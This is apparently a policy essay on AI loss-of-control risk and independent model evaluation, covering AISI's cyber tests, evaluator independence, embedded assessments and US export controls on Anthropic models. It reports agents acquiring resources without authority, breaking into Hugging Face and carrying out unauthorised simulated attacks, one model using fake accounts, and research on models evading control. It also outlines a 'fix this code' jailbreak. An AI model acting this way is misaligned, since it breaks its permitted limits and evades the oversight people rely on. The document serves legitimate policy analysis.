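Suppose a government can halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage by requiring independent testing and stronger containment, at a cost of $2 billion, including the cost of delayed products. If the government waits, it may get a clear warning in time to introduce the same programme at the same cost and with the same effect. Or it may get no usable warning and face the disaster unprotected. A warning comes only if the disaster is on its way.

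If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, acting now has an expected cost of $7 billion, made up of $2 billion for the programme and $5 billion in expected damage (half of 1 per cent of $1 trillion). If the government waits and a disaster is on the way, the cost depends on whether a warning comes first. With a warning, the government pays $2 billion for the programme and faces expected damage of $500 billion. Without one, it loses $1 trillion. If both cases are equally likely, the average cost is $751 billion. Multiplying that by the 1 per cent chance of disaster gives waiting an expected cost of about $7.5 billion, slightly more than acting now.

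The table gives the expected cost, in billions of dollars, for other assumptions.

| Chance of disaster if nobody acts | Act now | Wait, with a 90% chance of a timely warning | Wait, with a 50% chance of a timely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 27.0 | 27.6 | 37.6 |

Waiting is better if the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, even with unreliable warnings, while acting is better if the chance is 5 per cent, even with reliable ones. In between, the better choice depends on whether the government expects to be warned. The cost of the programme matters just as much. If it were $20 billion instead of $2 billion, waiting would be cheaper in every row.

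No official assessment supplies the probability that this calculation needs. One way to estimate it is to assign a probability to each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument, assuming the earlier steps hold, and multiply the six together. Giving every step 80 per cent produces about 26 per cent, while giving every step 50 per cent produces less than 2 per cent. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten without either making an obvious mistake.

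Extinction is also hard to fit into this method. If its harm is treated as almost unlimited, a one-in-a-billion chance justifies nearly any expense, and the same reasoning would apply to every other far-fetched danger. But a government that leaves extinction out of the calculation because it cannot put a value on the harm has in effect counted that harm as zero. The example also assumes that the programme reduces the risk. The Trump administration's strongest reply is that restrictions might instead increase it by letting a less careful country take the lead, in which case no probability of disaster would justify them. This argument applies less to testing and incident reporting than to a long pause, because they slow developers less.

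### Findings that would move each side

People who prefer to wait should become more worried if an agent kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, or copied itself to outside computers and survived there. So should an escape from a facility that independent experts had judged secure, because it would count against the more ordinary reading of the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes that governments watch for such events the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack, by choosing the warning signs in advance. This would make each new incident harder to explain away. The Hugging Face agents had already shown two of the institute's indicators, acquiring resources without authority and pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended.

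People who want early action should become less worried if capable agents stayed inside well-designed containment for several years, or if AI progress stalled. They should also become less worried if researchers understood models well enough to predict how they would behave in new situations.

Both sides could also learn from how often agents break rules as they become more capable. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A lower rate in later models would be reassuring only if researchers could show that the models had not simply recognised the simulation.

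## How independent assessments are made and what limits their independence

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The test is a useful example of a government assessment because AISI published its method, its results and its doubts about what they meant. Like most such tests, it also needed the developer's permission.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

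Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company presumably gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) access under the institute's "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", which its director, Henry de Zoete, later mentioned in a letter to MPs that appears in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not explain the terms of access, such as how long the testers could use the model or whether Anthropic saw the results before publication.

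They started with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attacker must combine dozens of steps across many computers.

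AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). It imitates a company's internal network, and the attacker tries to steal sensitive data from a protected database. To reach the data, the attacker has to map the network, steal passwords, move from one computer to another and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

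The testers told Mythos Preview to attack the network and gave it access. Each of its ten attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts must therefore have averaged about 18.

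Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The result also depends on the token limit, because Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

The following month, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The difference from the earlier version's result could, on its own, be luck. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no model had completed it before.

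AISI published the success rates, the number of runs and the token budgets, along with charts comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models. It described the range in a separate paper. The testers also listed ways the range was easier than a real network: nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but they could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

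The test shows much less about loss of control. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack the network, so its score measures how well it can attack, not how likely it is to attack without instructions. A model that completed the range every time might still be less likely than a weaker one to attack a network uninstructed when doing so would help with a task. The network also had no defenders, so the testers could not learn whether people would notice such an attack in time to stop it.

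The score also leaves out much of what an agent does along the way. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only that the booking is correct will miss a huge mistake the agent made earlier. Counting steps on The Last Ones is better than checking only the outcome, but the 32 steps belong to an attack the testers planned, so the count would miss anything else an agent did.

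No one could have predicted from the April score that a Mythos model would use fake accounts in another AI Security Institute (AISI) test a few months later. AISI has separate research programmes that are more relevant to such behaviour. One is on how people can oversee a somewhat misaligned system, and another is on whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

### Five parts of independence

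An assessor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Five things matter most:

- access to the model, meaning who decides whether the assessor can examine it, in which version and for how long;
- money, meaning who pays for the work and could stop paying;
- the right to publish, including findings that embarrass the developer or the government;
- choice of questions, meaning who decides which dangers to look for;
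- legal power to demand information or to act on a bad result.

The table compares four kinds of assessor on these points, as of early December 2026.

| | AISI | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office | Third-party evaluators such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can demand access in order to evaluate a model | Each developer decides |
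| Money | £66 million a year from the government | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a temporary loan | EU budget | Varies; some take developers' money and others refuse it |
| Right to publish | Publishes many of its results | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 | Can publish, but must protect trade secrets | Often subject to the developer's redactions |
| Choice of questions | Sets its own research agenda | Follows government priorities, mainly national security and foreign competition | Compliance with the AI Act, and systemic risks | Agreed with the developer |
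| Legal power | None over developers | None over developers | Can require changes, restrict a model and impose fines | None |

The EU AI Office is the only one of the four that can assess a model without the developer's consent, but its powers are new and its staff may be too small to use them often. AISI has more money and testing experience than the US centre, but a company can refuse it access. Both institutes are part of the governments they advise, so they are more independent of developers than of government.

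Strength in funding, access or freedom to publish does not make up for weakness in the others. A well-funded institute without special access can test only publicly available models. An evaluator that has full access but may not publish its findings is useful mainly to the developer.

In early 2026, METR had strong access to AI companies' internal models but shared control with the companies over what it published. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

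METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This makes it better than a pre-release test at catching dangers in models that a company does not release. But readers had to trust that the facts the companies withheld would not have changed the conclusions.

Developers can influence what outside assessors study even when the assessors choose their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes some of the company's outside assessments as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated these assessments across several areas of risk, including deception and cyberattacks. A team that chooses its own experiments can still miss a danger outside its assigned area.

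### The US centre in 2026

The US centre, then still called CAISI, had good access to models in early 2026. In the spring, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. A tester using the public version may measure how well a model refuses to help rather than what it can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

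Over the same months, the centre lost its leaders and its public voice. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Officials could reasonably worry about a director judging his former employer's models, but they could have raised that concern before he took the job.

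His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as the centre's acting director.

In May, the Commerce Department took a section about the three company agreements off its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and in August Congress began asking why. Transformer's sources said the testing continued. There are good reasons to keep some cyber results secret, but AISI has shown that a government can publish success rates and limitations while withholding the details.

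In November, the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear the new arrangement will lead officials to change or soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Informality makes this harder to detect, since a formal instruction to drop a finding would probably leave a record.

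Closeness to the White House could also help the centre. Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to them. If the president's advisers dealt with the centre directly, its work might get more attention, and an office that the president values is more likely to be funded.

There is some support for this argument in Britain, where AISI's chief technology officer has also advised the prime minister and the institute lists Downing Street's backing among its resources. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US centre advise senior officials directly and receive at least $84 million a year.

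AISI has kept publishing while staying close to the prime minister, so outsiders can compare what it tells the public with what ministers say. The US centre moved closer to the White House after it stopped publishing. By November its regular budget was still only $10 million, so the move had not yet brought the money its defenders hoped for.

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ in whether they include a loan to the centre. The Associated Press used the centre's regular budget of $10 million, which it put at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that was spread over two years, and concluded that AISI had almost six times as much.

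At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the centre's regular budget and 5.7 times its budget including the loan. Both comparisons are roughly right. The smaller ratio better describes what the centre could spend in 2026, but the loan will run out, so the larger one describes its long-term position. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

Congress could make the centre harder to marginalize by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June. The bill would write the centre's duties into law, raise its budget to $20 million and require a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed housing it in another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome bad news about an American product. A legal mandate would protect the centre's existence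 and some of its money, but it would not by itself give the centre a right to examine models.

### How access can be withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit it. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told MPs that nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

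Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which would be consistent with that policy if American testers had finished with Astra first.

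The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models. That is a serious reason when a model is very good at finding security flaws, because each extra group with access adds some risk of a leak. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two new GPT-6 models on 22 September, so if the companies delayed access as requested, customers could use these models before Britain's testers had examined them.

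It is less clear how far the request explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the request. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. Before Politico's report, some British officials had suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The White House request is the more likely explanation, because of its timing and because Anthropic had always cooperated before.

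The White House reversed its policy in October after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. He announced on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release, and LBC reported that AISI's scientists were already testing the latest ones, including Google's Gemini. When Bloomberg asked how durable the agreement was, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

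AISI lost access and regained it within about six weeks because of decisions in which it had no formal say, so more money or better scientists would not have prevented the loss. As far as anyone has reported, it had not broken any agreement or published anything that offended Washington.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised that Anthropic and OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could learn things that testing a finished model cannot reveal, such as when an unwanted behavior first appeared in training and whether the company's own monitors caught it. Both companies have linked the arrangement to their promises in the White House Accord.

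Anthropic began by giving six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to a redaction in public but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed.

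These are good terms for an evaluator with no legal power. They appear to result from bargaining, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans to offer an intermediate level of access that will let evaluators see more and publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

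Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator seems at odds with this, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

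Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may not be financially dependent on Anthropic in a strict sense. But managers who hope to win more joint projects have a reason to assess the company leniently. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work bears most directly on loss of control. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align or control them. They will examine four questions:

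- whether training rewards models for doing this;
- whether difficult tests can provoke it;
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally;
- whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

AISI's test of Mythos Preview could not have answered any of these questions, because an evaluator would need training data, records of internal use and versions of the model saved during training, which only the developer has.

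METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. An evaluator that the developer might buy has a conflict of interest even if it takes no fee.

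In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of this. Researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

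If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer is therefore unlikely to use them to pass on a private warning. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is reasonable, because an outsider who can read every message at a company will learn commercial secrets unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but he thought it had not kept Altman's promise.

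Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that worried AISI's directors, but it cannot publish results about such models. It gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

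The developers also choose which evaluators to admit, and the Associated Press noted that they can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. OpenAI could end its arrangements with Transluce and Apollo by not renewing their pilots, which last six weeks and four months respectively.

Being able to disclose a company's restrictions publicly gives evaluators some protection. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. A company that hid evidence or ended an assessment early would risk embarrassment. This deters a company only if customers, investors or officials care, and if the evaluator is willing to risk not being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first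 report while negotiating access for the next assessment.

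## Whether assessments change government decisions

An evaluator can have full access to a model and publish all its findings without changing what a government does. Officials may read an assessment before deciding, decide first and cite it afterwards, or never read it. They may say they followed the evidence in any of these cases, so their word alone doesn't show which happened.

### How to recognise influence

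The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If a ministry bans a model on Monday and its testers finish on Wednesday, the test cannot have caused the ban. Who took part in the decision also matters, because a technical result rarely influences people who have not read it or heard a tester explain it.

If an assessment changed a decision, the decision should also fit the finding. If testers find that a model helps people make pathogens and the government responds by barring foreigners from using it, something other than the finding probably shaped that response, since citizens can make pathogens too. It helps to ask what officials would have done if the test had found that the model didn't help.

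None of these checks proves that an assessment changed a decision. Officials can ignore a finding that came before their decision, and a tester may attend a meeting without anyone listening to her. Most accounts of private meetings also come from people who want to look good.

### Britain's letter to business leaders

By 15 April 2026, AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, and two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, had written an open letter to business leaders. They repeated AISI's findings that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model the institute had assessed before, and that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. They did not mention AISI's warning that nobody was defending the network in its main test.

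The ministers asked businesses to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, and rehearse how they would respond to a serious incident;
- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as software updates and backups, and ask the same of their suppliers;
- follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre and join its free service that warns organisations of possible attacks.

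AISI's result probably influenced this letter. The test came first, the ministers cited it, and AISI belongs to the department Kendall ran at the time. But the ministers acknowledged that they recommended the same precautions against ordinary attacks, so the advice would have been sound even if Mythos had done badly on the test. The test mainly gave them a reason to write at that moment, and that reason did not depend on Anthropic's description of its own product.

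It was also an easy decision, since the letter required little of the government and nothing of AI developers. AISI's November letter to the prime minister may be a harder test of its influence, because acting on that warning could mean placing duties on powerful companies.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted both.

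The main dates come from Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way around Fable's safeguards. |
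| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. |
| 12 June, after 5 p.m. | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes export controls. Anthropic takes both models offline by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls. |
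| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5. |

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds were a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

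The letter did not explain the specific danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials and people close to them gave several explanations later:

- David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault that Amazon found.
- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, as reported by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
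- Another official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered.
- Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that China could gain access to Mythos and copy it.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

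These explanations are compatible, but they would justify different measures.

### What Amazon had found

A jailbreak is a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, described this one in a response quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its answers into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

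Anthropic later repeated the exercise with weaker models, including some from other companies. It said that several of them found the same flaws and every model it tried could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Moussouris had received the report from the company. But other security experts made a similar point in an open letter, according to CyberScoop. Even if the NSA confirmed that the technique worked, this would not show that it gave attackers anything new.

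### Why the order is hard to explain by the jailbreak alone

Amazon's warning triggered the order, but some officials already wanted controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for them before Fable's release. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

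The controls make more sense as a response to that worry than to the jailbreak. A flaw in Fable's safeguards is a reason to repair Fable or withdraw it from everyone, including Americans, but it is little reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design. Officials could reply that they had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and that export law was the quickest tool they had left. The mismatch therefore suggests but does not prove that they used the jailbreak as a pretext.

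The government's own testing centre, then called CAISI, seems to have had little say. Transformer reported that CAISI tested the model days before the takedown and that its director, Chris Fall, was briefed. But the officials named as taking part in the first discussions were Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler, the national cyber director and several White House aides. Fall met Anthropic for technical talks the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had hardly affected the outcome.

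Kessler's testimony suggests the opposite. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. Outsiders cannot check this because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

The only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when the researchers reached that view. If they had already reached it about the old safeguards by 12 June, the Commerce Department acted against the advice of its own testers or without asking for it. If they reached it later, there may have been no conflict.

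### How the controls ended

Testing probably had more influence on the government's decision to lift the controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

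But the two sides were also bargaining. According to Transformer, Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for its tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

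His withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites the export bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the better classifier or the promises mattered more.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. Its source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had seen a preview of the model, and Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

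OpenAI began a limited release on 26 June, which Quartz (2026) reported would go to 20 partners at first. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but they could not explain how officials chose among them. According to teiss, Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers" but not to extensive safety testing.

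CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release after more testing and meetings (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since Trump's June order rules out mandatory clearance. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary process.

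The request came before the last round of tests, so those tests cannot have caused the delay. They may have ended it, if CAISI found nothing alarming. But Altman had told employees at the outset that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and it came after 13 days, so it might have come then anyway. The government has not published the results that would distinguish these possibilities.

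### Similar findings, different decisions

Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour instead of one narrow task. OpenAI reproduced and addressed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

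Forkast found it inconsistent that the government restricted Fable over one narrow jailbreak while GPT-5.6 went on general release after an independent institute had found several that were potentially more severe. If test results had determined these decisions, GPT-5.6 should have faced stricter treatment than Fable.

Officials may have had legitimate reasons to treat the two companies differently. OpenAI fixed the reported faults before the public could use the model, while officials believed that Anthropic was refusing to fix its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also says that the models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. However, the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months, which may have influenced its decision, though Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection.

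A common scale would make it easier to compare jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Moussouris's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first three, but it might score higher on the fourth because many people might think of typing "fix this code". AISI's jailbreaks would score much higher than Amazon's on the second. Officials would need to be wary of this scale because Anthropic designed it and might have avoided export controls if it had been in use.

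### What developers do with the findings

Outside tests have a clearer effect on developers than on governments. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. OpenAI's documentation for the earlier GPT-5.5 had sections on CAISI's biological and cyber tests, and CAISI may report some weaknesses privately, so this does not show that CAISI finds none.

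AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The test therefore led OpenAI to change its product, but no outside tester confirmed that the changes were enough.

Developers can often repair a fault without missing a launch date, so they have little reason to resist doing it. They have much more to lose from stopping a release. There appears to be no public case of a developer or government stopping one because of an independent evaluator's finding. The closest case is Fable, but it was already on the market, and the finding came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of what it could do, and Anthropic withheld the first Mythos model from the public on its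 own judgement.

This record could reflect success, with developers repairing every fault in time to avoid cancelling a launch, or it could mean that no finding, however bad, can stop a launch.

### When a test looks like approval

Government testing could also do harm if people take it as a certificate of safety. American officials have encouraged this mistake. Lutnick spoke of approving Fable, but a week later the White House denied that it approves models. Anthropic cited testing by the US government and AISI when it defended Fable's safeguards.

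A test usually covers less than the public assumes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that its controlled evaluations do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from a model. A clean result for one model also provides no evidence about the developer's other work. Two days after GPT-5.6 went on general release, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that involved an unreleased model.

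Supporters of testing reply that without it, customers would have only the developer's word, which deserves less trust. AISI also refuses to call any system safe, and readers are unlikely to mistake a published list of jailbreaks for a safety certificate. These are good replies when the testers publish their results, but they do not help much with CAISI's work, because a company can quote the flattering part and readers cannot look up the rest. A company that cites a government test could at least state which version the testers examined, when, and for which dangers.

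### Evidence that would settle the question

Officials could remove much of the doubt about the June 2026 order by publishing a few documents. A short summary of CAISI's findings, dated before 12 June, would show whether the order followed or contradicted CAISI's assessment, and it could leave out the jailbreak. If a summary would still help attackers, the government could give it to a congressional committee before acting and publish it once the developer had fixed the fault.

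If governments stated their reasons, people could compare one decision with the next. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that Lutnick's letter was not public and that nearly everything known about it was second-hand. He warned that a series of such actions can start to function as a rule that nobody has openly debated. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, similarly complained about policy being made by private letter. Kessler said at the same hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, but a government can explain an order without adding new rules.

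The third reform would require the government to say, within a fixed time, whether it accepted an assessment and what it intended to do. It could still reject the testers' advice, since they may know little about the economic or diplomatic harm that acting on it could do. Neither AISI nor the US centre can demand such an answer today, and even the EU's scientific panel can only alert the Commission, which need not act.

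Requiring officials to answer every finding in public could lead them to order fewer tests or press testers to soften their conclusions before publication. The requirement would therefore work best for an institute that chooses its own questions and can publish without permission.

Even with all three reforms, officials could cite only the findings that suited them. The most convincing evidence that assessments influence government would be a choice officials had not wanted to make, for example if testers' findings led them to postpone a launch they had already welcomed.

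## Political incentives behind the positions

Test results explain only part of what governments do about AI. Politicians also want to win elections, attract investment and keep up with other countries, and companies spend heavily to persuade them. Five incentives could push a government towards one position or another, and each predicts something different:

- **Rivalry between states:** a government that fears falling behind will avoid restraining its own developers and refuse agreements that limit them.
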